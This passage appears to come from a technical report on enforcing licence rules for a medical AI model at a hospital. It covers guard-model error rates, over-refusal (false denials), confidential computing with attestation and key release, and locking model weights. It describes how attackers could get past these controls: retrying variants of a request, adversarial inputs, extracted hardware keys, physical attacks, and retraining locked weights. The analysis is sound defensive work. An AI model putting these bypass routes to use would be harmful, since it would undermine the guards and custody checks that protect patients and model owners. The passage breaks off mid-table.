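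The second part consists of the 1,594 requests from public OpenFGA and Cedar examples, with the policy engines' decisions as the correct answers. The test portion has 1,215 requests, of which the engines allow 767 and deny 448.

| Guard | Correct | Incorrect approvals (of 448) | False denials (of 767) | No usable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.1% | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 84.2% | 12 | 174 | 6 |
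| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4% | 261 | 111 | 0 |

Both requests described earlier led to errors. The 27B model's only incorrect approval let Bob view the folder, and gpt-oss-safeguard refused to let Diana view her expense claim.

These requests don't need a guard model, because the engines already decide them correctly, but they are a useful test because the right answers are not in dispute. They also show that a model's score on one test can be a poor guide to its score on another. gpt-oss-safeguard made no mistakes on the plain-English scenarios but refused 23% of the lawful requests under formal policies. All the scores may be somewhat too high, since the models may have seen the public examples in training.

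### When a block is a formatting failure

A gateway should block a request when it cannot read the guard's verdict. But if it logs every block as a denial, someone reading the log could mistake a malfunctioning guard for a strict one.

Jing and colleagues showed this by asking for verdicts in different formats. One format, structured review, required a JSON object listing the policy's requirements, the guard's findings and quoted evidence. In one run with Qwen3.5-9B, none of the 80 forbidden operations went ahead, but the guard had correctly denied only 22 of them. The other 58 failed because software couldn't parse the guard's reply, usually due to a JSON syntax error. Only 10 of the 80 lawful operations went ahead.

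The researchers then restricted the model's output to text that fitted the required JSON structure. This restriction contains no information about permissions, but it made every verdict readable. The guard now allowed 71 lawful operations instead of 10, and it still allowed no forbidden ones. In three further runs with some randomness in the output, the repaired guard allowed six, zero and three forbidden operations, so readable verdicts were not always correct.

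A repair can also break requests that used to work. In the first run, the repaired format allowed thirteen lawful operations that had been refused when the model was asked for a bare decision, but it refused two that had been allowed. One of the two was an update to a care plan by a clinician who had properly taken over the patient. The hospital should therefore keep a fixed set of lawful requests, such as a routine dose calculation by Amina, and rerun them after every change.

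The guard's log should also distinguish "denied" from "no verdict". According to its model card, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-120b works correctly only in its own response format. An update to the surrounding software could break that format, and the hospital would then see a sudden rise in blocked requests with no change in what staff were asking.

### What the error rates mean on a ward

Suppose 10,000 requests reach the guard each day, 1% of them are unauthorised, and the guard has the error rates of Qwen3.5-27B on the formal policies. Then:

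false denials per day = 9,900 × 10/767 ≈ 129

incorrect approvals per day = 100 × 1/448 ≈ 0.22

The guard would make one incorrect approval every four or five days, but this estimate rests on a single error, so the true rate could easily be several times higher. It would also refuse 129 lawful requests a day and correctly stop roughly 100 unauthorised ones, so most refusals would be mistakes. Jing and colleagues warn that users who meet repeated false denials may switch a guard off or grant broader permissions.

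To measure its own error rates, the hospital needs someone to label a sample of requests independently of the guard. Counting blocked requests is not enough. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a guard for AI agents, points out that a block rate is not a false-denial rate.

The benchmark's figures wouldn't hold for deliberate attackers, because they don't submit a random sample of requests. They can try many versions of a request, keep the one that works and use it again. Even if each attempt had only the benchmark's 1 in 448 chance of success, and the attempts were independent, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed with probability 1 − (447/448)^100, or about 20%. Attackers who learn where the guard is weak would succeed more often. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) found in *SoK* that some adversarial inputs got past all thirteen guard configurations they tested.

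They also measured false alarms on harmless text. The highest false alarm rate for any guard was 8.3% on ordinary instructions and 22.1% on harmless prompts that look dangerous. A hospital's questions about overdoses and poisons resemble the second group, so the rate on ordinary instructions may understate how often a guard would wrongly flag doctors' questions.

### Adding a second reviewer

One way to reduce incorrect approvals is to require two guards to approve each request. Together, they cannot approve more requests than either would alone. Jing and colleagues calculated the effect from verdicts they had already collected.

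| First guard | Added guard | Incorrect approvals removed | Lawful approvals lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | 260 of 261 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-9B | 0 of 1 | 109 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1 of 1 | 171 |

Adding a second guard helps greatly when it is stronger than the existing one, but mostly adds refusals when it is weaker. The order of the guards doesn't change which requests both approve, but it does change how much output the models generate. Running the 9B model first cuts the 27B pair's output by about a quarter compared with the 27B model alone, because requests that the 9B model refuses never reach the 27B model. This reduction comes with the 109 lost approvals.

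Whether gpt-oss-safeguard is worth adding depends on how common unauthorised requests are and how bad each error is. Let π be the share of requests that are unauthorised, and let r be the harm of an incorrect approval divided by the harm of a false denial. Leaving aside running costs, the second guard pays for itself when

π × r × 1/448 > (1 − π) × 171/767

When π is 1%, r must exceed about 9,900. On the ward, false denials would rise from 129 to about 2,340 a day, and one incorrect approval would be prevented every four or five days. Even that benefit is uncertain, because the pair's record of no incorrect approvals in 448 cases shows only that its rate is below about 0.7%, with 95% confidence, and the 27B model alone had a rate of 0.2%.

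OpenAI combines guards differently. For self-harm and biology, small, fast classifiers first flag anything that might be relevant, and a slower reasoning model then judges only what they flagged. The reasoning model can clear flagged content, so an oversensitive classifier need not cause false denials. But the reasoning model never examines anything the classifiers miss, so for R4 the hospital would want a first stage that flags too much.

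### Delay and running costs

Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, write the response time of a model with guards on both questions and answers as

L = T_question check + T_model + T_answer check + 2 × T_network

The delays add up because each step waits for the one before it. Reported measurements range from 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different guard models. In tests by Wang and colleagues, most guards added no more than half a second. The slowest guard reasons before it decides, and it took longer on answers than on questions because it had to wait for the model to finish answering.

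Average response times can hide delays at busy times. *Persona Guardrail* kept 90% of its calls under 100 milliseconds on one accelerator (a processor for AI computation), but at 30 requests a second the slowest 1% took longer than that. Some guards for robots are far slower. One guard tested in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) made the robot's agent take about 20 times as long on safe tasks.

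Reasoning accounts for much of the computing time. On the formal policies, Qwen3.5-27B typically generated 2,733 tokens per verdict, gpt-oss-safeguard 823, and Qwen3.5-9B, which didn't reason, two. At 10,000 requests a day, the 27B model would generate about 29 million tokens daily. If the hospital's server produced 100 tokens a second for each request, the model's typical verdict would take 27 seconds, a long wait for a pharmacist with a patient. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computation in some of its launches.

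Li and colleagues reduce the delay by training a guard to do most of its reasoning in ten internal steps, without writing them out. The guard ran about eleven times faster than a similar-sized model that wrote out its reasoning, and averaged 84.5% accuracy on their main tests. OpenAI sometimes runs the check in the background while the user reads the answer. This would be a poor choice for R4, as would streaming unchecked answers.

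### What an outside guard cannot see

A guard outside the model has access only to the text going in and coming out. Khatri and colleagues argue that this gives it no more information than an attacker, who also works only with text. They propose probes, small classifiers that read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. Their probe for Llama-3.1-8B has 12.6 million parameters, about 0.16% of the model's size, and ran alongside the model in under a millisecond.

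On two public test sets, the probe performed about as well as WildGuard, a guard model with 7 billion parameters. Its F1 score, which combines missed harms and false alarms, was 83.5% on one set and 82.7% on the other, compared with 81.9% and 84.4% for WildGuard. The researchers did not test the claim that probes give defenders an advantage over attackers. They left adversarial prompts out of their third test set and list robustness to attack as future work. They also write that an attack has already succeeded by the time an outside filter sees the response. For R4, this is overstated, because a guard can still block a harmful answer before anyone reads it.

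A probe needs access to the model's activations, so the hospital could add one to its own copy of a model but not to a model it reaches only through a service that doesn't expose them. A probe also wouldn't supply missing facts about the user, such as whether they are a pharmacist or a nurse, so R3 would still depend on the staff directory.

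## Encrypted models that run only on approved hardware

No gateway or guard model can control a copy of the weights on another server, so the company could encrypt the weights before delivering them. The hospital's machine would still have to decrypt them before using them. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that computing an answer requires direct access to the weights, the input and the output. On an ordinary server, the decrypted weights sit in memory, where anyone who controls the operating system can copy them.

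The hospital, in turn, has reason to be wary of software it cannot inspect. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* points out that whoever runs the machines cannot assume a model owner's program is harmless.

### Memory the administrator cannot read

A trusted execution environment addresses the company's side of this problem. For large models, it is usually a confidential virtual machine, a complete guest operating system that runs on the hospital's server but is closed to the server's own software, called the host. The processor encrypts the guest's memory with keys that the host never has, detects tampering with that memory, and signs a record of the software loaded at launch (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

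A large model also needs graphics processors (GPUs), and their protection varies by generation. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), NVIDIA's H100 encrypts its traffic with the CPU but leaves its own memory and the direct links between GPUs unprotected. The newer Blackwell chips encrypt those links, but sources disagree on whether they also encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* lists memory encryption among the improvements, whereas *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) describes the memory as protected by access controls, not encryption. The difference would matter if an attacker could attach probes to the GPU board.

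### From a challenge to a key

The company builds the guest image, which contains the operating system and the inference server. It signs the image, encrypts the weights, and gives the decryption key to a key broker along with the conditions for releasing it. The broker is the policy decision point and relies on measurements, which are hashes of the software and firmware a machine has loaded.

The hospital then starts the image. The exchange that follows combines NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* with a key-sealing method from the Weight Custody Manifest, described below.

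1. The broker sends a fresh challenge, a random number that it will accept only once.
2. Software inside the guest creates a temporary pair of keys. The private key stays in protected memory.
3. The processor signs the measurements of the guest and its launch settings, and the GPU signs a report on its firmware and mode. This evidence includes the challenge and is tied to the temporary public key.
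4. A verifier checks the signatures, looks for revoked certificates, and compares the measurements with the values that the company approved.
5. If every check passes, the broker encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key, so only this guest can open it.
6. The guest decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering questions.

The signatures in step 3 depend on secrets that the manufacturer put into the chips. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how this works for an NVIDIA GPU. Each GPU has a unique identity key fused into it and a certificate for that key. The GPU derives a separate attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware. A verifier follows a chain of five certificates, ending with NVIDIA's own root certificate.

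The challenge prevents replay. If an administrator records valid evidence on Monday and submits it on Tuesday from a machine with altered software, the broker refuses it because it contains Monday's challenge. The temporary key prevents relaying, in which the altered machine forwards Tuesday's challenge to an approved machine and passes back that machine's genuine evidence. The evidence passes every check, but the broker seals the model's key so that only the approved machine can open it.

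### The release condition applied to R2

The broker's decision is a conjunction, meaning that every part must be true:

release = P ∧ H ∧ M ∧ F ∧ K ∧ L

- P: the policy is the one the broker was set up to apply, with valid signatures.
- H: the evidence comes from approved, unrevoked chips in confidential mode.
- M: every measurement is on the accepted list.
- F: the challenge is fresh and unused.
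- K: the broker will seal the model's key to the temporary key named in the evidence.
- L: the licence is active.

Under NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities*, a system must "fail closed", meaning it must refuse when the evidence, the policy or the reference data do not match. A missing item therefore counts as false.

R2 allows the model to run only on approved machines, and the company has to decide what "approved" means in H. It could accept any genuine chip of a certain type or list the identities of the hospital's own chips.

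| Attempt to load the model | Check that fails | Key released? |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's server with the approved software | None | Yes |
| Same server with a modified inference program | M | No |
| Same server with the GPU's confidential mode off | H | No |
| Evidence recorded the day before | F | No |
| Identical server at another clinic, policy lists chip types | None | Yes |
| Identical server at another clinic, policy lists individual chips | H | No |

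If the policy lists individual chips, the company must also update it whenever the hospital replaces a broken GPU. The evidence identifies the chip but not its location, so the broker would not detect it if the hospital moved the whole server to another building.

Measurements also help with R1, which relied on a version number that an altered program could still report. Altering the ward application changes the measurement if the application runs inside the guest. If it runs on a nurse's computer, the measured inference server has to authenticate it another way.

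### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open format for such conditions. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explains it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest identifies the weights, lists the accepted measurements of the serving software and specifies the hardware evidence the broker must require. It can also link to an OpenSSF signature. The specification has not reached version 1.0.

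The builder, who makes the model, and the custodian, who runs the key-release service, both sign the policy. The medical company could do both jobs or appoint a third party as custodian. Because both must sign, the custodian cannot add a measurement to the manifest without the builder's consent. But the custodian also holds the model's key, and a dishonest one could release it without checking the manifest. If the company wants to protect the model from the hospital, the hospital should therefore not be the custodian.

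The broker also has to "pin" the genuine manifest by recording in advance which manifest to apply. Otherwise, an administrator could write a permissive manifest, sign it with two new keys and submit it with the request. Both signatures would be mathematically valid.

Siddique demonstrates the broker's decision with two requests that use the same manifest. The first contains an approved measurement, and the broker releases the key. The second contains the measurement of a modified serving program, and the broker refuses because it is not on the accepted list.

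### Renewal and revocation

The Weight Custody Manifest requires the protected software to renew its authorisation at set intervals, so that revocation also applies to a model that is already running. If the authorisation lapses, the software must stop serving the model and wipe the key from memory. R5 can then take effect without the hospital's cooperation, provided that the measured software does both.

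The renewal interval involves a trade-off. Let T be how long one authorisation lasts and r how often the software tries to renew it. If the company revokes the licence just after a renewal and the hospital blocks all further messages, then:

longest use after revocation = T

shortest outage that can stop lawful use = T − r

With T at 24 hours and r at 1 hour, the hospital could keep using the model for a day after revocation, and the ward could keep using it through any outage of up to 23 hours. With T at 1 hour and r at 10 minutes, revocation takes effect within an hour, but a 50-minute outage could stop the model. The software cannot safely be more lenient about a blocked connection than about a refusal, because the hospital controls the network and can make a refusal look like a blocked connection.

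These limits assume a reliable clock. If the guest takes the time from the host, an administrator can slow the host's clock and make a one-hour limit last a week. Agentic AI Foundation notes that deployment teams must supply a suitable time source and connect renewal to the program that serves answers. The company could also limit the number of answers between renewals, which requires no clock. Wiping the key needs care, because a program can mark a key as deleted while a copy remains in memory. The decrypted weights must be wiped too, because a model that is already running no longer needs the key.

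### What the 91 test cases cover

OPAQUE published the manifest with a suite of 91 test cases covering manifest signatures, decisions to release a key, requirements for a running model and the lineage of derivatives. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* reports that the cases fall into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10, and that the reference software passes all of them.

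All 91 tests use synthetic evidence. The suite generates its own root certificates instead of using the chip makers' and skips the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence. The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process with a placeholder key, and it loads no model. A passing test shows that the code makes the right decision for a given input. It provides no evidence that a real GPU's report would verify, that the host cannot read the guest's memory, or that the key is gone after a lapse.

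OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. It also reports that two independent builds of its software matched across 5,948 files. The matching builds help outsiders confirm that the published program comes from the published source, but they don't test the program's security. The company would still have to repeat the tests on the hospital's own server.

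### NVIDIA's deployment design

NVIDIA's reference architecture divides responsibility similarly. In its *Trust & Threat Model*, the model provider defines the approved software and the conditions for releasing the key. The customer decides which questions go in, where answers go and what to log. The platform operator starts the machines and keeps them running but never receives readable weights. At the hospital, the customer and the operator are the same organisation.

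NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a version validated on servers with eight RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs each. The security company Fortanix supplies the verifier and the key service. The guest does not allow remote login. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, Dell and SpaceXAI use the same NVIDIA technology to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises.

Operators can check an installation with the tests in NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*. They try to start an unapproved image, change a launch setting, switch off the GPU's confidential mode, and use expired reference data. The machine should get no key in any of these cases. In another test, the model provider disables the key, and the next startup must fail. That test does not cover a model that is already running, so the manifest's renewal duty would be a useful addition for R5.

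NVIDIA states that the design offers no protection against a malicious guest image from the model provider, which leaves the hospital at risk. A sealed program that handles patient data could try to send the data to the provider, and the hospital's administrators could not inspect the program to find out. They can block outgoing connections except those to the key service and other agreed addresses. They can also ask for a source code review and a build that outsiders can reproduce, to confirm that the reviewed code has the approved measurement.

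### The cost in speed

NVIDIA advertises that inference in confidential mode on Blackwell chips reaches up to 98% of normal performance. The test used an HGX B300 server with Intel TDX and ran Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model stored at 8 bits per weight, on SGLang with additional patches for confidential mode. NVIDIA varied the load from 4 to 256 simultaneous requests, with inputs of 1,024 and 8,192 tokens and outputs of 1,024 tokens.

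Throughput, in tokens generated per second, fell by 1.0% to 7.5% across fourteen combinations. The simple average loss was about 3.9%, and only two combinations lost 2% or less, so retaining 98% of throughput is a good case.

Results from other groups depend heavily on software.

| Source | GPU | Serving software | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 | SGLang with patches | 1.0% to 7.5% |
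| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Well configured | About 1% to 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Stock configurations | 30% to 40% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Mainly vLLM | 13% to 27% |

Confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's own arithmetic. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication at 99.8% of normal speed. The delay comes from encrypted communication between the processor and the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that each piece of work the processor submits takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In their synthetic test, each generation step involved about 181 submissions and took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode. When they recorded the whole step as a single unit of work, it took only 1.04 times as long.

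Yin and Wang's serving figures mostly come from single runs, so they are better evidence of large effects than of exact percentages. In one workload, turning off a scheduling feature that normally saves time recovered 57% of the loss.

Slow startup can be a bigger problem than slower answers. With the default loader, a model of about 120 billion parameters took 287 seconds to load in confidential mode. Yin and Wang's loader cut this to 8.4 seconds. Asad and Grunseid did not measure attestation or virtual machine startup. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at startup, so it does not slow individual answers, though a system with regular renewals would repeat some of that work.

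### Approved software that exports the weights

A measurement identifies a program but does not show that the program is safe. If the approved inference server has a debugging command that saves the weights to disk unencrypted, its measurement is still on the list. The hospital's administrator could then use the command to obtain a readable copy without defeating any hardware. NVIDIA likewise says its design does not protect against vulnerable inference code.

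The company therefore has to remove every export function before it approves a version. If it later finds a flaw, it must also take the old version's measurement off the list. Otherwise the administrator can start that version, still receive the key and exploit the flaw. Samsung's Knox packages had the same problem with old policies.

The attestation evidence may not cover some of the hospital's equipment. Yin and Wang found that on B300 servers with several GPUs, the host runs the software that controls the links between the GPUs. The guest can check that the links appear healthy, but the evidence does not cover the controlling software or its routing tables. Neither H nor M can therefore include a condition on that software yet.

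### Stolen hardware keys and physical attacks

Attestation assumes that only a genuine chip can sign with its key. An attacker who extracts this signing key can use an ordinary computer to sign a false report that lists the approved measurements and the computer's own temporary key. The report passes every check in the release condition, and the broker seals the model's key to the attacker's machine. Help Net Security observes that a valid signature does not show whether it came from an authorised key or one extracted from the hardware. The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key once it learns of the theft, but revocation does not protect weights the attacker has already decrypted.

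Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on confidential computing chips. In one, they place a small circuit between the processor and its memory modules, record the encrypted traffic and look for patterns that reveal secrets. Other methods measure a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, or open the chip and probe it. Side-channel attacks can also infer secrets from timing or shared caches, sometimes with software alone.

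Vendors have generally replied that their products do not promise to prevent physical attacks. NVIDIA's threat model excludes both physical attacks and side channels, and the AI company Cohere lists both as remaining risks in its *Security Model*. OPAQUE refers readers to the research and does not claim to have solved the problem.

That reply is more convincing for a cloud than for this licence. A cloud customer mainly fears an administrator attacking through software, and the cloud company can control who enters the building. Under R2, the party that the rule restrains owns the building, and its staff could open the server without anyone from the company seeing. Most hospitals have neither the skill nor the motive for such an attack, but a thief who wants a very valuable model may have both.

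### Outages and the chip maker

The model can start only if every condition is met, so a failure unrelated to the hospital's conduct, such as a key service outage or an expired certificate, can prevent it from starting. If starting the model requires three independent services, each available 99.9% of the time, all three are available together 99.7% of the time, and a restart would fail during about 26 hours a year. NVIDIA recommends storing GPU reference data in advance at sites without an internet connection. The hospital should also have a way to calculate doses without the model.

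Several of these services depend on the chip maker. NVIDIA puts the identity key into each GPU, runs the root certificate authority and publishes the measurements of genuine firmware. Even when Intel's service checks the processor, Intel relies on a separate NVIDIA service to check the GPU against those measurements. The broker could refuse a legitimate machine if NVIDIA published a wrong value or revoked a certificate by mistake, and it could accept a fake one if an attacker took over the root authority.

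IETF's *CoRIM* (2026), a draft internet standard, defines a common format for reference values. This could help the company run its own verifier or change suppliers, but the manufacturer would still have to vouch for its chips.

### R4 needs a filter inside the measured software

Attestation can prove that the hospital runs the approved inference server with the approved weights, but not that the model's next answer will be acceptable. An unmodified model has the same measurement whether it gives an acceptable answer or a forbidden one, such as an answer that helps a patient harm themselves.

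The company can make release of the key depend on R4 by putting a content filter in the guest image. If an administrator removes the filter, the measurement changes and the broker withholds the key. The container described at the start lacked this protection. The protection works only if every answer passes through the filter and the image has no setting that turns it off.

The measurement also has to cover the guard model's weights, its written policy and its blocking threshold, which together determine the filter's verdict. NVIDIA's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing* warns that a confidential virtual machine cannot guarantee the integrity of applications and data outside the attested set. If the guard reads its policy from an unprotected disk, the hospital could replace that policy with one that permits everything without changing the measurement.

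Measuring a filter does not correct its mistakes. The company may have more trouble finding them, because NVIDIA's design hides questions and answers from the model provider. The hospital's clinicians would have to review disputed cases and report errors, and each correction to a measured policy would need a new approved measurement before the ward could use it.

R3 still depends on the hospital's honesty. Measured software can require a signed statement that the user is a pharmacist, but the hospital runs the staff directory and can sign that statement for anyone.

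## Models whose weights need a key to work

Once a machine has decrypted an encrypted model, anyone who can read the machine's memory has a fully working copy. Another approach alters the network itself so that it loads on any machine but gives useless answers unless the user supplies an access key. The company would then have to guard only the key.

The survey *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026) calls this approach model locking and finds it much less developed than methods for proving ownership after a theft. The access key can be a cryptographic key, but it is often something else, such as a pattern in the input, a reordering of numbers or a list of missing weights. A thief may get good answers from the model without finding the key.

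### Where the secret goes

The oldest schemes put the secret in the input. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes methods from 2018 and 2020 in which developers transformed every training example with a secret key. The trained network then worked only on inputs transformed the same way, and each new key required more training. *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (2025) avoids this retraining with an image model that works only when the picture contains a secret patch.

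*SpanKey* (Yan, 2026) uses a secret key to scale the numbers that pass between a network's layers. Networks can learn to ignore such a signal. When Yan trained an image classifier only with correct keys, its accuracy was 90.4% with a correct key and 90.1% with a wrong one. Yan then added a "reject" output and trained the network to choose it whenever the key was wrong. Accuracy was then 90.3% with a correct key and zero with a wrong one.

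Other schemes change the weights. AdvParams and NNSplitter, both from 2023, altered selected weights and kept the original values as the key. CoreLocker (2024) disabled the most influential parts of a network, and the key restored them. ADALOC, Wang and colleagues' method, develops this idea.

### A layer with three weights

Suppose the last layer of a network receives the values 6, 1 and 2 and multiplies them by the weights 0.5, −1 and 2:

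6 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) + 2 × 2 = 6

The company can lock this layer by reordering its weights to 2, 0.5 and −1. The same values then give 6 × 2 + 1 × 0.5 + 2 × (−1) = 10.5. The key is the instruction "move the third value to the front", which turns the incoming values into 2, 6 and 1, so the result is 6 again.

The company can instead replace the largest weight with zero. The result falls to 3 − 1 + 0 = 2, and the key is "position 3, value 2".

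Both locks have weaknesses that also affect large networks. Anyone who has the key can restore the original weights and save a file that works without a key. A thief without the key can undo the second lock with one correct answer, because solving 3 − 1 + 2w = 6 gives w = 2. A real network has too many missing weights to solve for by hand, but the thief can train it on correct answers instead.

A wrong result can also look normal. If the output were a dose in milligrams, a tablet computer on the ward that failed to load its key would show 10.5 instead of 6, without any warning. Yan's reject output avoids this problem in a classifier. With other locks, the ward application should first test the model on an input with a known answer.

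### Reordering in language models

*LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) locks language models of about 4 to 8 billion weights by reordering values inside one block of the network. Large models tolerate random damage, but their performance depends heavily on unusually large values, so LLA chooses the neurons that produce them. It first blends these values so that a thief cannot restore most of the performance by finding a few important positions. It then shuffles them in groups of 16. All four models tested became unusable without the key.

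The researchers attacked the lock by adjusting a guessed order of the neurons until the model's answers resembled those of a working copy. With 256 protected neurons, the attack restored at most 86% of them to their original positions, and with 8,192 at most 38%. Each run was limited to two hours on a workstation with one graphics card, which is little computing time for an attempt to steal a valuable model. An older type of lock, which flips signs instead of changing the order, did worse, and the attack recovered its entire key for one of the models.

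LLA keeps the key in an AI chip with an added reordering circuit, so the hospital would need special hardware. Li and colleagues concede that a thief with enough computing power could replace the locked block through distillation (training a new network on a working model's answers).

### How ADALOC locks and updates a model

ADALOC addresses a problem that made earlier locks impractical. Organisations often fine-tune a model after receiving it, and changing its weights can undo the lock. The owner must then lock the model again and send out a new file.

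ADALOC creates the lock as follows:

1. In each layer, add up the absolute values of the weights belonging to each neuron or filter.
2. Rank the neurons by this sum and select the top 5%.
3. Record the positions and values of their weights. This list is the access key.
4. Set those weights to zero in the copy for distribution.

Large weights have the most influence on the output and tend to change most during fine-tuning. An authorised user can therefore restore these weights from the key and train only them on new data, leaving the other weights fixed. Afterwards the key has new values at the same positions. The locked file doesn't change, so the company would only have to send authorised users the new values. "Re-key-free" means that nobody has to design a new lock, even though the key's values change.

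| Model and task | With the key | Without the key | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 81.4% | 1.2% | 1% |
| BERT, AG News (news topics) | 87.2% | 25.3% | 25% |
| ResNet-152, updated for Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 92.60% | 10.01% | 10% |
| ResNet-152, updated for CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 91.26% | 10.00% | 10% |
| ResNet-152, updated for CIFAR-100 | 88.88% | 1.02% | 1% |

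In the same three update tests, models locked with AdvParams, NNSplitter and CoreLocker still reached between 76% and 93% accuracy without a key. The comparison shows that ADALOC's lock survives the owner's updates, but not how well it withstands a thief, who has no reason to leave the other weights fixed.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, training only the key worked nearly as well as full fine-tuning on images but worse on a test of sentiment in tweets, although they conclude that it works as well on every network they tested. DenseNet-121 reached 81.14% on CIFAR-100 with key-only training, compared with 81.97% after full fine-tuning, and some other image networks did better with key-only training. On TweetEval, the tweet sentiment test, DeBERTa reached only 66.2% with key-only training, compared with 74.5% after full fine-tuning.

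They also derive a bound on how much the lock reduces variation in the network's output. If the lock removes a share α of the weights in each of L layers, the main term of the bound shrinks to at most (1 − α)^L of its former size. For α = 5% and 20 layers, that is 0.95^20, or about 36%. That reduction would not guarantee useless answers, so the measured accuracy is better evidence that the lock works than the theorem. All the measurements come from classifiers, and the researchers warn that text-generating models may behave differently.

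### Retraining without the key

A thief who holds the weights can inspect and retrain all of them. Yan tested retraining on a locked network that recognises handwritten digits and found that the lock had left most of what the network had learned intact. With a new final layer and 50 labelled images, the locked network recovered to 97.9% accuracy, while a network trained from scratch on the same images reached 64.8%.

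*LymphNode* (2026) reports a smaller recovery. After fine-tuning on 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data, its locked model reached 52.46% accuracy, compared with about 95% before locking.

The only removal attack that Wang and colleagues ran against ADALOC was also fine-tuning, with up to 20% of the original type of data. It recovered at most 6.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, 26.6% on CIFAR-10 and 28.3% on Fashion-MNIST. These figures are suspiciously low, because a fifth of the Fashion-MNIST training set is 12,000 labelled pictures, enough to train a simple new classifier to more than 80% accuracy. The attack was therefore probably poor, and its results are weak evidence of the lock's strength.

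Wang and colleagues rely on an earlier analysis of CoreLocker for distillation, pruning (removing less important weights) and adapters, instead of running new tests. They also exclude attackers who exploit knowledge of how ADALOC selects its key. Such attackers are realistic, since the zeros in the locked file show exactly which weights are missing.

The hospital would be better placed than most thieves because it has medical records to train on and, while its licence lasts, can collect as many correct answers from the working model as it likes.

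Some recent work uses "locking" for a different goal. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) restructures a network so that fine-tuning takes more resources, but anyone can still run it without a key. This could discourage retraining but would not control access. According to the paper, an attacker who inspects the model can easily reverse simpler structural defences.

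### One key for every copy

A leaked key unlocks every copy of the model that shares it. In Yan's scheme, the software uses a secret table to generate a fresh key for each use. Anyone who has the table can also generate working keys, and on the digit task a randomly generated key gave 99.2% accuracy.

ADALOC's standard key is made up of the model's own largest weights, so every customer with the same model would have the same key. The company could vary the key by removing a random half of the top 10% from each customer's copy. Wang and colleagues tested this kind of selection as a way to make the choice of key more flexible, and it lowered ResNet-152's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 88.88% to 80.94%. However, two customers could combine their locked files to fill in about half of the weights missing from each, leaving only about 2.5% of the model's weights missing.

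The company cannot take back a key that someone has copied. It can withhold the keys for later versions, but the copied key still opens the old version because that locked file has not changed. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the key in protected hardware, which makes the lock depend on the attestation and key release described earlier.

### The OML proposal

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) defines what an ideal lock would have to do. The name stands for open-access (people can run the model on their own machines), monetizable (the owner can charge for each use) and loyal (the model enforces the owner's rules before answering).

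In their scheme, each question x needs its own permission. The user sends the owner h(x), a short value computed from the question, such as a hash. If the owner approves, the user receives a token p_x, made with the owner's secret key. Let M be the original model, M′ the locked one, and "dist" a measure of how much two answers differ. The lock must meet three conditions:

dist(M′(x, p_x), M(x)) ≤ ε_utility

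dist(M′(x, p), M(x)) > ε_robust, for every invalid token p

time of M′ ≤ (1 + ε_overhead) × time of M

Here ε_robust must be larger than ε_utility. In words, answers given with a valid token stay close to the original model's, answers given without one differ more, and the check adds little delay.

The lock must also withstand an attacker who can read all the weights and has obtained N authorised answers. The attacker should have only a small chance, within feasible computing time, of building a copy that works without tokens or forging a token for a new question. A program that checks the token and then runs the ordinary model does not meet this requirement, because the attacker can delete the check.

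Cheng and colleagues give three theoretical results:

- No lock is secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers, because the attacker can record the answers or train a copy on them.
- A secure lock would exist if indistinguishability obfuscation worked for AI models. This technique rewrites a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. The argument takes for granted that the check is hard to remove from some equivalent version of the program, so it falls short of a full proof.
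- The owner must limit the number of authorised answers to N < c × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε². Here c is a constant, d measures the complexity of the type of model, ε is the error the attacker will accept, and 1 − δ is the attacker's chance of success.

By the last formula, an attacker needs about four times as many answers to halve the error. But staying below the limit doesn't make the model safe, because someone who wants to copy only the dose calculations may need far fewer answers than the formula gives for the whole model.

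Sending a hash keeps the patient's question inside the hospital, so the company cannot read it. The company could still count requests and stop issuing tokens after revocation, but it could not tell whether the patient was asking for a dose or for help with self-harm.

### From obfuscation to cryptography

Cheng and colleagues compare four ways to build the check into the model.

| Method | How it protects the check | Main drawback |
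|---|---|---|
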